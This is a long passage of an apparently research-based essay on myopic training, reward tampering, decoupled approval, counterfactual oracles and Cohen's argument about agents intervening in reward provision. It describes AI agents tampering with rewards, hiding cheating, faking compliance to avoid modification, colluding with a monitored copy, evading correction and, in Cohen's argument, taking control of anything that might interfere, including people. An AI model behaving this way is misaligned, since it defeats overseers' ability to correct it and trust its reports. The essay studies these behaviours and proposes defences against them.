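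Supervised updates favour consequence-blindness but don't guarantee it. A capable network that had come to value low error for its own sake could work out that a forecast of 1 would cause a run. Further training on the outcomes would push the forecast down again, because the run would fail to happen a tenth of the time, but nothing would correct the network after training stopped. (A design called a counterfactual oracle avoids the problem by scoring only forecasts that nobody has read.)

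Developers could also undo the protection by choosing between finished forecasters. If they ran a different forecaster in each of several cities and kept the one with the lowest error, its forecasts would probably be near 0 or 1.

### A game against one's past self

Krueger and colleagues tested whether myopic updates hide incentives whose rewards come only on later steps. They studied auto-induced distributional shift, a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. Such a change can be helpful, as when a collision alarm helps drivers avoid the crashes it predicts. But a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks could also improve its results by making readers more predictable or by driving away unpredictable ones.

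One of their tests adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agent plays against its own previous action, which it cannot see. The table shows the agent's reward.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | ½ | 0 |

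Defecting adds half a point now and subtracts a full point on the next step. An agent that always defects averages −½ per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating is like walking to the button next door, because the agent gives up reward now for more reward later. A myopic learner should defect, and agents trained with REINFORCE and a discount factor of zero almost always did.

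In the other test, which is supervised, a network predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. If it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes trivial to predict, but that guess adds at least 0.25 to the squared error on the current step. A network trained with ordinary gradient descent kept its guesses near zero.

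### How selection brings foresight back

The experimenters then added an outer loop of population-based training, which runs many learners at once. At a fixed interval of training steps, it compares their latest results, overwrites the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, and slightly changes the learning rates. The rewards and losses stayed the same, and each learner's own updates remained fully myopic. Yet with large populations and short intervals, the agents often cooperated, and the predictors gave up accuracy on one number to make the other predictable.

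Unlike a myopic update, the outer loop compares whole policies. An agent that keeps cooperating benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so it can outscore a defector by the end of the interval. An outer loop could likewise favour an agent that walked to the button next door early on and pressed it on the last step, even if every gradient update favoured staying at the desk.

Cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single step, so a longer horizon cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now was probably cooperating a step ago and so tends to receive a higher reward now. In support of this, when they used REINFORCE as the outer loop to maximise total reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only with intervals longer than one step.

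The correlation can also mislead a learner that has no outer loop. With a discount factor of zero, Q-learning estimates each action's value as the average reward that has followed it. If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But the agent usually repeats its previous action, so cooperating usually follows cooperation and earns 0, while defecting usually follows defection and earns −½. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time, and this persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

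The Q-learning result depended on the starting conditions. The experimenters gave the agent an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as though it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. The result also depended on the agent being unable to observe its last action. If it could, it would keep separate estimates for the two rows of the table and learn that defecting earns half a point more in both.

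The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner to arrive, which makes the cooperator look worse by comparison. In both tests, this reduced the far-sighted behaviour to nearly its level without an outer loop. However, with only ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

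Context swapping failed in a third experiment, which simulated a news site with ten kinds of reader and ten kinds of article. Showing readers an article raised their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Swapping barely reduced the extra change. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable because the copies of the site diverged and came to require different predictions.

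They built the recommender's influence on readers into this simulation, which they call extremely crude. The experiment therefore shows that an outer loop can strengthen such an influence once it exists, but doesn't estimate how large the influence is on real sites.

Developers who never use population-based training still compare models, adjust settings and discard versions that perform badly. *Non-myopia stories* treats this as a weak outer loop, since engineers choose between far fewer agents, and leaves open whether the selection is strong enough to produce foresight. Whether it favors tampering would depend largely on how developers measure performance. If they keep the model with the highest observed reward, they may be selecting for patient tampering that the myopic updates did not reinforce.

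### Cooperation between copies

An agent that cares only about the present step could also act for the sake of later ones. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives the agent +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent that wants reward should press it.

But the agent's predecessor faced the same choice, probably with the same reasoning. If both press, the present agent gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if both refrain, it gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's may therefore refrain. For refraining to have the higher expected reward, the predecessor only has to be more than 10 percentage points more likely to have pressed if the present agent presses than if it refrains.

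A critic would reply that the predecessor's choice can no longer change, so pressing now adds 1 whatever that choice was. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes. Xu and Hubinger suggest building agents that reason this way, but they also note that such agents might choose to rewrite themselves to reason differently, because causal reasoning does worse in many such situations.

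Myopic training should also push agents towards pressing. The present agent receives the −10 from its predecessor whether or not it presses, so on average the −10 doesn't affect how REINFORCE compares the two actions, and pressing earns 1 more. *Non-myopia stories* concludes that myopic training selects against this sort of cooperation unless it also raises present reward. A model no longer faces that pressure once training ends.

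The argument from copies applies less well to the button next door. An agent at the desk can see that its predecessor did not walk to the button, so walking now cannot be evidence that its predecessor did. To walk, the agent would have to follow a policy of walking because agents with that policy do better overall, even though it knows that it will not benefit itself. This takes more unusual reasoning than refraining from pressing the first button.

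Cooperation between steps becomes easier if a later action can change an earlier action's score. Suppose a training system stores every score until the end of the episode and then updates the agent. Once the agent reaches the button, it could change the stored score for walking from 0.2 to 10. The update would then strengthen walking, even with a discount factor of zero. Designers could prevent this by making each score final before the next action, much as BoMAI's sealed room keeps the door shut until an episode's rewards are final.

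Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers whether an agent that had gained control of the scores would reward the earlier actions that helped it. If the agent cared only about the return from its current action, it would have no selfish reason to do so, and in theory reinforcement learning selects for agents that do not. At each earlier step, the agent would also be tempted to leave the risky work to other actions. But rewarding the earlier actions would require almost no sacrifice, so caring slightly about other actions might be enough. Redwood Research is therefore not much reassured by the difficulty of such cooperation, although it expects cooperation to be harder for agents that care about single actions than for those that care about whole episodes.

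### Not knowing which step it is

Xu and Hubinger change the button so that the cost of 10 falls on every agent after step 1,000. An agent that knows it is on step 5 should press. If it does not know which step it is on, pressing is worth

1 − 10q

where q is the probability that it is already past step 1,000. It should refrain if q is above 10 per cent. This agent has no concern for its successors and refrains only because it may be one of the agents that pay.

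A language model may be similarly unsure whether it is in training or in use. Redwood Research suggests that a reward-seeking model might act as though it were in training no matter how strong the evidence that it isn't, because a model that stopped doing so whenever it judged training to be over would sometimes be wrong and lose reward. Such a model could keep trying to please or deceive a grader that no longer exists.

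### Rewards from far away

Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, asked a related question in the title of a February 2026 post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* A discount factor of zero does not limit who provides the reward for the present action or how long that reward takes to arrive, as with the user who rates an assistant a week later.

*Fitness-Seekers* gives the example of a model that monitors another copy of itself for misbehaviour. The misbehaving copy could argue that if the monitor stays silent, the copy will take over and then reward the monitor for that decision. Giving the reward would take very few resources, because the copy could retrain the monitor on the stored record of the decision. Redwood Research suggests that developers might delete these records, and adds that the monitor may be too short-sighted for a later reward to influence it anyway.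 *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, 2026) extends the concern to outsiders, who might use remote incentives to influence such a model without breaking into the company that runs it.

How a model responds may depend on whose reward it treats as its own. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) distinguishes a model that pursues only the reward that reinforces its present action from one that pursues reward for every copy with the same weights. Human-written text usually refers to an AI model by name, as if all its copies were one individual, and a model could learn this broader idea of itself before reinforcement learning begins.

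Training penalises a model's concern for later episodes only if episodes affect one another. Some developers, for example, train a model to report in a separate episode whether it cheated on an earlier task. A model that wanted future copies to keep using the same trick might hide the cheating, and it would score badly on the report. Where episodes do not affect one another, as in most present training according to the post, this concern does not lower the model's score and may survive. Of the reward-seeking models likely in the near future, the post assigns 55 per cent to those that care only about the present episode, 25 per cent to those that care about later episodes and hide this to avoid being changed, and 20 per cent to those that care about later episodes but do not hide it. These figures are judgements with little experimental evidence behind them.

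Caring about the future might even increase an AI's present reward. *Non-myopia stories* describes an AI whose trainers reward it each day for the number of stamps it collects, but that has come to want only blue ones. If it is myopic, it passes up other stamps and loses reward. If it cares about later days, it may collect every colour so that training doesn't change its preference and it can pursue blue stamps later. Training that rewards only the current day's stamps would then favour the far-sighted version.

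Training could correct the AI's preference for blue instead of lengthening its horizon. The argument assumes that lengthening the horizon takes a smaller change to the network, which nobody has shown to be generally true. In its July 2026 account of reward-seeking, OpenAI also says that a model may pursue a grader's approval either for its own sake or to avoid modification.

The stamp collector's strategy requires a model to think about how training will change it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, which Apollo Research published on 15 October 2026, reports that a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai sometimes does this. A myopic agent could also think about how training will change it but give the matter no weight, so evidence of far-sighted behaviour would have to come from the model's choices. An experimenter could offer the model the same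 immediate rewards twice, telling it once that training will continue and once that training has ended. If its actions changed because of what it expected training to do to it, it would not be acting for the present step alone.

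## Separating the judgement from the action it judges

An action can inflate its own score only if it can affect the route by which the score reaches the learning algorithm. A sealed room is meant to keep the action from affecting that route. Decoupling doesn't prevent such interference, but it stops a tampering action from getting credit for the corruption it causes.

The most direct way to separate the judgement from the action is to have the agent describe each action and a human overseer score it before the agent carries it out. The action cannot corrupt a score that is already final, but the agent has to wait for a person at every step. Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval to give similar protection while letting the overseer answer later.

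### Doing one thing and asking about another

Under decoupled approval, the agent makes two separate choices at each step: an action to carry out and an action to ask about. The policy-gradient version works as follows:

1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy. It then draws a query k, also an action, from the same policy and independently of a.
3. It carries out a, which moves the world into a new state, s′.
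4. It receives the overseer's approval of k plus any corruption in the new state, δ(s, k) + c(s′).
5. The learning algorithm uses this score to change the probability of k.

If k were always the same as a, this would be ordinary myopic training on approval.

In the button example, the overseer gives an approval of 1 for working and 0 for pressing. Pressing adds 10 to the score with probability 0.9. Suppose the agent is equally likely to choose either action. The table shows the average score for each combination.

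| Action carried out | Asked about working | Asked about pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Press | 10 | 9 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Ordinary training uses only the cases in which the two actions match. It compares 1 for working with 9 for pressing, so it strengthens pressing. Decoupled training uses all four cases and compares 5.5 with 4.5, so it strengthens working. The button still corrupts the scores, but it adds 4.5 to both averages. The gap between them therefore equals the gap in approval, which is 1, and would stay the same however much the button added.

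### Why the corruption cancels

The proof takes only a few lines. Let π(k|s) be the probability that the policy chooses k in state s, and let ∇log π(k|s) be the change to the agent's parameters that makes k more likely. A policy gradient multiplies this change by the score, so the expected update is the expected value of

[δ(s, k) + c(s′)] × ∇log π(k|s)

The corruption c(s′) depends on the action the agent carried out, which it drew independently of k. The expected value therefore splits into two parts:

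E[δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k|s)]

The last factor is zero because averaging ∇log π(k|s) over the policy gives the sum of the changes in all the actions' probabilities, and these changes cancel since probabilities add up to 1. The remaining part is the update the agent would have received without any corruption. In ordinary training, k and a are the same action, so the expected value does not split into separate factors and the corruption stays in the update.

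This result is about the average update, and individual updates can still strengthen pressing. When the agent presses half the time, the corruption adds noise with a standard deviation of about 5, five times the gap in approval that training has to detect. A button that added 1,000 instead of 10 would make the noise 100 times as large, and averaging it out would take about 10,000 times as many scores. The noise shrinks as the agent presses less often.

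The proof also does not guarantee that training will reach the best policy. Uesato and colleagues point out that training a neural network can get stuck, with or without corruption.

### A correction for Q-learning

The Q-learning version needs an extra correction because the two choices are independent only for a given policy, and the policy changes during training. When the policy favours pressing, the agent both presses more and asks about pressing more. It therefore receives most of its answers about pressing while corruption is high, which inflates the estimated value of pressing even though asking about it causes no corruption.

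The correction makes each update larger the less likely the agent was to ask that question. Uesato and colleagues tested it in 100 runs from random starting estimates, using the version of the button example in which tampering always adds 10. The agent's estimates favoured the honest action on more than 80 per cent of steps in 98 runs with the correction. This happened in 15 runs without the correction and in none with ordinary approval training.

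The researchers suspect that neural networks make the correction less effective, which may be why decoupled Q-learning still tampered slightly more than the secure agent in the Unlock Door task. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the work in the Alignment Newsletter, thought the difference could be noise.

### What the overseer needs to notice

Decoupling requires less of an overseer than disapproval does. In Shah's example, an assistant trains on a file of its user's satisfaction ratings and could rewrite the file to show perfect scores. If the assistant asks about rewriting the file, the user only has to see that this would not help with any task. They don't have to realise that it would corrupt the training, or work out how large a penalty would deter it.

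But the proof shows that the agent learns what the overseer approves of, which is good behaviour only if the overseer judges long-term consequences well. Decoupling can make this harder, because the overseer has to judge actions that the agent may not carry out and whose results nobody will observe. Uesato and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a trained network as the overseer. They cite earlier systems that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback as evidence that people could give enough feedback in a reasonable amount of time.

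Shah's main reservation is about tampering that nobody can undo. The REALab experiments reset the room after each episode, so the effects of accidentally knocking a block did not carry over to the next one. If an agent exploring at random overwrites the code that computes its reward, declining to reinforce the action does not repair the code. Decoupling is better suited to tampering that does harm only through many small acts. Shah adds that a system able to reason about its actions in advance might never try tampering if it had no incentive to.

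### Actions that raise only their own score

The cancellation depends on corruption affecting every answer equally. It fails for what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise only the scores for questions about themselves. For example, an assistant might send its overseer a persuasive message about the value of persuasive messages.

Suppose the button adds its 10 only to answers about pressing, and the agent presses with probability p. Asking about working now gives 1, while asking about pressing gives 9p on average. If the agent presses half the time, pressing scores 4.5 and training reinforces it. If p is below one ninth (about 11 per cent), working scores higher and training makes pressing even rarer. Under ordinary training, pressing would average 9 no matter how rare it was.

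Decoupling can therefore protect an agent that starts out mostly honest, even when the assumption fails. Uesato and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in REALab, where corruption was not purely additive, but they did not prove it. The protection is weaker for an agent that has already learned to tamper often.

The proof for policy gradients also doesn't address generalisation. It considers the update in one state at a time, but a neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so an update in one state also changes its behaviour in others. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent could have an incentive to tamper in new situations even if good safeguards had prevented tampering throughout its training.

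### The question can also influence the overseer

Decoupling protects the score from the action the agent carries out, but not from the question the agent asks the overseer. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls perfect decoupling impossible because anything an overseer learns about an action can change their mind. It argues that, in practice, decoupling only presents the information about an action in a less coercive form.

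This influence is harder to deal with than a self-aggrandizing button because it works even if the agent never carries out the action. Suppose an appealing description of pressing adds 2 to the score for pressing. In the original example, this raises the average for pressing from 4.5 to 6.5, above the 5.5 for working. Making pressing rarer would not help, since the overseer would still read the description whenever the agent asked.

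Designers could tell the overseer less, but the overseer would then make worse forecasts. Xu and Hubinger point out that, in Ngo's example of the propaganda novel, an overseer who never reads the novel is safe from its propaganda but cannot predict how it will affect readers. If the overseer rejects every action they cannot assess, the agent can take only actions with obvious and immediate benefits, which makes it less useful.

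The objection is strongest for a chatbot because the overseer usually has to read a reply to judge it. Any manipulation in the reply then reaches the overseer, whether or not the chatbot also sends it to a user. A robot's question about walking to the next room, by contrast, is very different from the walk.

### Separating the evidence from the answer

Some recent work on language models separates the evidence for a judgement from the model's output. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that advise shoppers. In ordinary training, shoppers rate the chatbot straight after the conversation, when they know only what it has told them, which rewards the chatbot for raising false hopes.

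One method has a second model simulate what happens after a chatbot advises a shopper, such as whether the television the shopper bought has the resolution they needed. The rater sees this outcome before giving a score. The simulation may contain mistakes, but these do not depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so exaggerating does not earn the chatbot a higher score.

Liang and colleagues scored each simulated purchase by its real value to the shopper. A product that failed the shopper's requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price. Under ordinary training, satisfaction ratings rose while the real value fell below zero. When raters saw even part of the outcome, both measures rose and the real value ended above zero. In one example, no product had the 8K resolution a shopper wanted. The model with ordinary training answered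 that two of them did, while the model trained with raters who saw outcomes correctly answered that none did.

A language model simulated the raters during training, but a study with human participants also favoured the new method. The method does not fully separate the score from the action, because the chatbot's advice still affects what the shopper buys. As in MONA's loan experiment, approval that depends on outcomes gives an agent an incentive to influence whoever produces those outcomes.

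*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) proposes a similar separation for agents that work unattended for long periods. A separate evaluator runs on its own schedule and checks databases, version histories and website statistics directly, never reading the agent's account of its work. This prevents the agent from improving its score by what it says about its work, but an agent that can write to those records could still falsify them.

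Separating a model's grade from its reward also reduced grade inflation in experiments by Africa and Ting. They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether developers deploy it.

### An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, but its answers can still change the world, as when a forecast causes a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only for answers that nobody reads.

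In most episodes, the oracle gives its answer, receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle according to how accurate it was. The reward is

I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign.

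The oracle's best answer is therefore the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer could affect people only in episodes where the oracle gets no reward. The oracle also has to be myopic across episodes, because an oracle that optimized for later rewards could use the answers people read to make future questions easier.

This protection has several costs:

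- The oracle learns only from erased answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased, it takes about a hundred questions to produce one training example.
- An automatic system has to be able to check the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody must test the treatment even when the answer has been erased. The checking system must also be secure against manipulation.
- People cannot simply put an erased question to a second oracle. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.
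- The answer may be wrong once people read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the last problem by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit. If investors saw it, the profit was 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if investors saw a prediction of 6, and the only published prediction that would have come true was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

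An error of this kind can be harmless or even useful. If an oracle forecasts an accident and people prevent it because of the warning, the forecast was wrong but useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which no real answers are lost, because they are erased only in the world model the system uses for planning.

Bengio and colleagues include counterfactual questions in their design for a "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone reading the answer knows the question's premise is false, so if their reaction affects the outcome, the answer describes the wrong world.

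Asking for a forecast that stays true after publication creates a different problem, because several forecasts may meet that condition. In Heitzig's example, forecasts of 10, 80 or 90 per cent for a start-up's chance of success could each come true, and an oracle free to choose among them could steer the outcome. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range fixed by a mathematical rule, which leaves it no choice. For simple questions, the range runs from the chance of the event without a forecast to a self-fulfilling forecast. In the bank example, the range would be 10 to 50 per cent if the chance of a run without a forecast is 10 per cent and customers react to a range no more strongly than to its upper end. The range is less precise than a single number, but publishing it does not make it false.

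In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) extend the separation to the whole training process. Their predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its published answers never influence its updates or the choice of which predictor to keep. This would also rule out the kind of outer loop that made myopic learners cooperate with their later selves. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with. They specify what the system must do but do not build it.

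Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of safe answers, which limits how much each answer can influence people. It too must maximize only its next reward, because a series of harmless answers could add up to a dangerous message. Two oracles that each supply half of an answer could cause the same problem, unless people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

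### Penalties for detected tampering

Designers can also try to detect tampering and penalise it. A detector that caught every case would remove the incentive to tamper, but with an imperfect one, training rewards any tampering it misses. The agent in REALab, for example, learned to move its blocks a little at a time, which escaped detection. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining penalties with decoupling, so that penalties discourage the tampering people can recognise and decoupling avoids rewarding the rest.

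They also suggest using a detector only to decide whether to deploy a finished system. An agent that never trains against the detector has had no practice at evading it. If developers train against it, a fall in detected tampering could mean that the agent has either stopped tampering or learned to hide it.

Recent methods apply penalties more selectively. *IR$^3$* (2026) tries to divide a language model's learned reward into a legitimate part and a part that reflects reward hacking. It then retrains the model on the legitimate part alone or subtracts the hacking part as a penalty. Any hacking that it mistakes for legitimate behaviour still earns reward.

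*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a system that controls which experiences an agent learns from. Before training on a new experience, the system predicts how the agent would develop with and without it. It compares the two futures using the agent's current estimate of value, and discards the experience if learning from it would make things worse. For example, a robot that has learned to value binning rubbish might press its reward button by accident. It could discard that experience, because learning from it would lead to less rubbish in the bin.

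The training system thus protects the agent's present goals, which a myopic agent would not do for itself. But the method works only if the agent's current values are sound. If they already favoured the button, the system would not discard the experience.

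## Whether the objective is the physical signal or what it measures

A robot can protect its goal of binning rubbish only if it has first learned to value rubbish in the bin and not the reward that follows. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an advanced agent cannot learn this difference from rewards alone. If people send a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the world, the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

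### Two explanations for every reward

Michael Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Cohen describes two models that explain all the rewards the agent has received so far:

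- In the distal model, the reward is the number on the box.
- In the proximal model, the reward is the number the camera sees.

The two models make the same predictions until something comes between the box and the camera. Suppose the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. It receives a reward of 1, which refutes the distal model. No experiment could refute the proximal model, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. An agent that runs the experiment therefore learns to pursue a high number in front of the camera. If it plans far ahead, its best strategy is to take control of anything that might ever interfere, including people.

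The argument depends on six assumptions. The table lists them in plain words, with a discussion of whether an agent that cares only about its next reward would meet them.

| Assumption | A one-step agent |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would | Can meet it, since a short horizon does not limit what the agent knows |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Can meet it, but information it could use only later is worth nothing to it |
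| It has no strong initial bias towards the distal model | Depends on the task, whatever the horizon |
| Testing the two models is cheap | Fails, because a test uses up the only step the agent cares about |
| Its range of actions makes it possible to seize control of the reward | Fails for slow schemes, but holds for whatever one action can do |
| An advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent in a contest that it is possible to win | Matters little, because the agent loses nothing if people stop it later |

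Cohen says that a sufficiently myopic agent should not try to take over the world, because the fourth assumption fails. The other entries in the right-hand column follow from the definition of a one-step agent.

### Tampering without an experiment

An agent that never tests the two models may still tamper on a guess. Suppose it thinks the proximal model is true with probability w. Honest work would bring the number on the box to 0.6 on this step, while holding up the paper would leave it at 0.5. Honest work earns 0.6 under both models. Holding up the paper has an expected reward of

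w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5w

This is more than 0.6 whenever w is above 0.2. A one-step agent holding the paper would therefore tamper even if it thought the distal model was three times as likely as the proximal one.

The agent might also get its evidence without running a test. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen points out that how far ahead an agent cares about reward is separate from how much past experience it learns from. A myopic agent can learn from every earlier episode. If a leaflet once blew in front of the camera, the reward recorded at that moment would count against the distal model, although the agent would never have chosen to run that test.

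The length of the horizon may depend on a physical signal. Cohen is fairly comfortable with an agent that maximises its reward over the next hour, since taking over the world in an hour would be hard. But if a clock ends the episode, the agent might be able to break the clock, which is much easier than taking over the world. Designers would then have to ask how long breaking the clock would take.

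### Objections to the argument

Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for a program that only plays chess. The model "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than one containing the Earth, a computer and a simulated game, so the program would not spend time on the more complex one. But an agent that does varied work in the real world already needs to understand computers and cameras, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

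Designers might try to rule out the proximal model by covering the camera themselves during training and telling the agent to disregard the rewards from those moments. They would need some way to tell it, such as a button, and the agent could then adopt a revised proximal model in which reward is the number the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button. Cohen thinks that enough complications of this kind might make the agent dismiss the proximal model from the start, and would like researchers to find out whether this could work.

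The interviewers also raised Turner's view that trained agents need not want reward. Cohen replied with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first attempts at each game to find out what raises the score, so it must treat the score as evidence about what it should do. The interviewers also compared training to evolution. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and works only through lives people have actually lived, so it has not yet adapted human desires to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy on imagined situations and correct it in advance. This second reply does not apply to an algorithm like REINFORCE when it learns only from actual experience.

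Another objection was that an agent could change a number in its own computer's memory much more easily than it could take over the world. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch the agent off, so the hack would be a poor way to get reward over the long term. This reply doesn't apply to myopic agents, which lose nothing by being switched off later.

The video game example shows that a capable agent may have to use reward as evidence, but that does not mean it must want the reward itself. A doctor uses a thermometer to check whether a patient's fever is falling but does not want to cool the thermometer. Whether an agent uses its reward in this way depends partly on what its designers build it to maximise.

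### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

Everitt and Hutter compare objectives using causal influence diagrams, which MONA's incentive theorem also uses. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the rewards it maximises, and circles everything else. Solid arrows show possible effects, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when making it.

As in MONA's theorem, an agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a path from a decision to a reward. If every path from the variable to a reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. The diagrams can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

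The 2021 version of their paper, written with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, starts the rocks-and-diamonds grid with the wrong settings. The agent at first receives +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. When it steps on a square marked as the user, both settings change to their intended values. As before, it can also flip either setting itself. The designers assume that the agent will not avoid the user's square or touch the settings. An ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by changing both settings to +1 and then collecting both rocks and diamonds.

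Let A₁ be the agent's first action, S₂ the positions of the objects after it, and Θ₂ the settings after it. The next reward, R₂, depends on both S₂ and Θ₂, so the diagram contains two paths from the action to this reward:

- A₁ → S₂ → R₂, through the objects
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, through the settings

Both paths are one step long, so a discount factor of zero leaves them in place. It removes R₃ and all later rewards from the agent's objective, along with longer paths such as A₁ → Θ₂ → Θ₃ → R₃. If a rock and a diamond already lie in the goal area, a myopic agent next to the diamond setting can still raise its reward from 0 to 2 in one move.

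### Judging the future by the present reward function

One way to cut the path through the settings is to have the agent judge future states with the reward function it has now. Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. An ordinary agent at step 1 maximises

R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

where R(S; Θ) is the reward for state S under settings Θ. The redesigned agent maximises

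R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …

The agent cannot influence Θ₁, because those settings were in place before it acted. In the example with one rock and one diamond, it still counts the diamond as −1 after stepping on the setting. It therefore expects a total of 0 from that move and gains nothing by making it.

If the settings change later, the agent will pursue something else. It might push rocks into the goal area for several steps, receive a correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and Hutter describe two ways for the agent to deal with this.

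In the first version, the agent accounts for later changes when it plans. It can foresee that an agent with different settings would undo its work, so it has a reason to keep its settings as they are. In the grid, it avoids both the user and the settings and keeps gathering rocks. It does not tamper to get easier rewards, but it also evades the correction its designers wanted to make.

In the second version, the agent plans as though its present reward function will control all its future actions, so it has no reason to protect or alter its settings. In the grid, it neither avoids the user nor steps on the settings, and it gathers diamonds as intended once the user has corrected it.

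For a one-step agent, these two versions are the same. The incentive to avoid correction runs along the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, which passes through a later action and ends at a later reward that a myopic agent does not count. The short horizon therefore removes the incentive to resist correction, while using the present reward function removes the incentive to flip a setting within reach, so both measures are needed to remove both incentives.

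These conclusions depend on assumptions about the reward function. Both versions require it to be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect it, the agent might change its reward function to persuade them that it would cooperate. Both also require the function to score states of the world and assign no value to what future reward functions are. The version that plans around changes needs a third assumption, that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

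### Learning what the designers intended

An agent that judges everything by its current reward function cannot prepare for a correction it has not yet received. Everitt and Hutter's second group of designs lets the agent anticipate corrections without gaining from influencing them.

Under direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward, which it never observes. It treats what people tell it as evidence about that reward. In the grid, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. If it knew a source was unreliable, it would not change its beliefs about the reward based on what that source said.

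Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the designers want rocks or diamonds. A user who is right 95 per cent of the time then sends the message "diamonds", which makes diamonds 19 times as likely as rocks. If the agent had forged the message, the message would be equally likely whichever the designers wanted, so the odds would stay even. The agent would gain nothing from the forgery, as long as its model of the evidence included the possibility of forgery.

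Supplying that model is the hard part, because the designers have to specify how likely each piece of feedback would be for each possible intention. The agent cannot check the model because it never sees the intended reward. Designers commonly assume that people act roughly rationally to get what they want, but feedback that an agent has corrupted may not fit this assumption. An agent with a faulty model might treat corrupted feedback as accurate or dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

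*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) had earlier proposed that agents use the reward signal to learn a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are. Everitt and Hutter removed the incentive to wirehead by restricting the agent's actions. The restriction is defined in terms of the agent's beliefs, so designers do not have to list every action that counts as wireheading.

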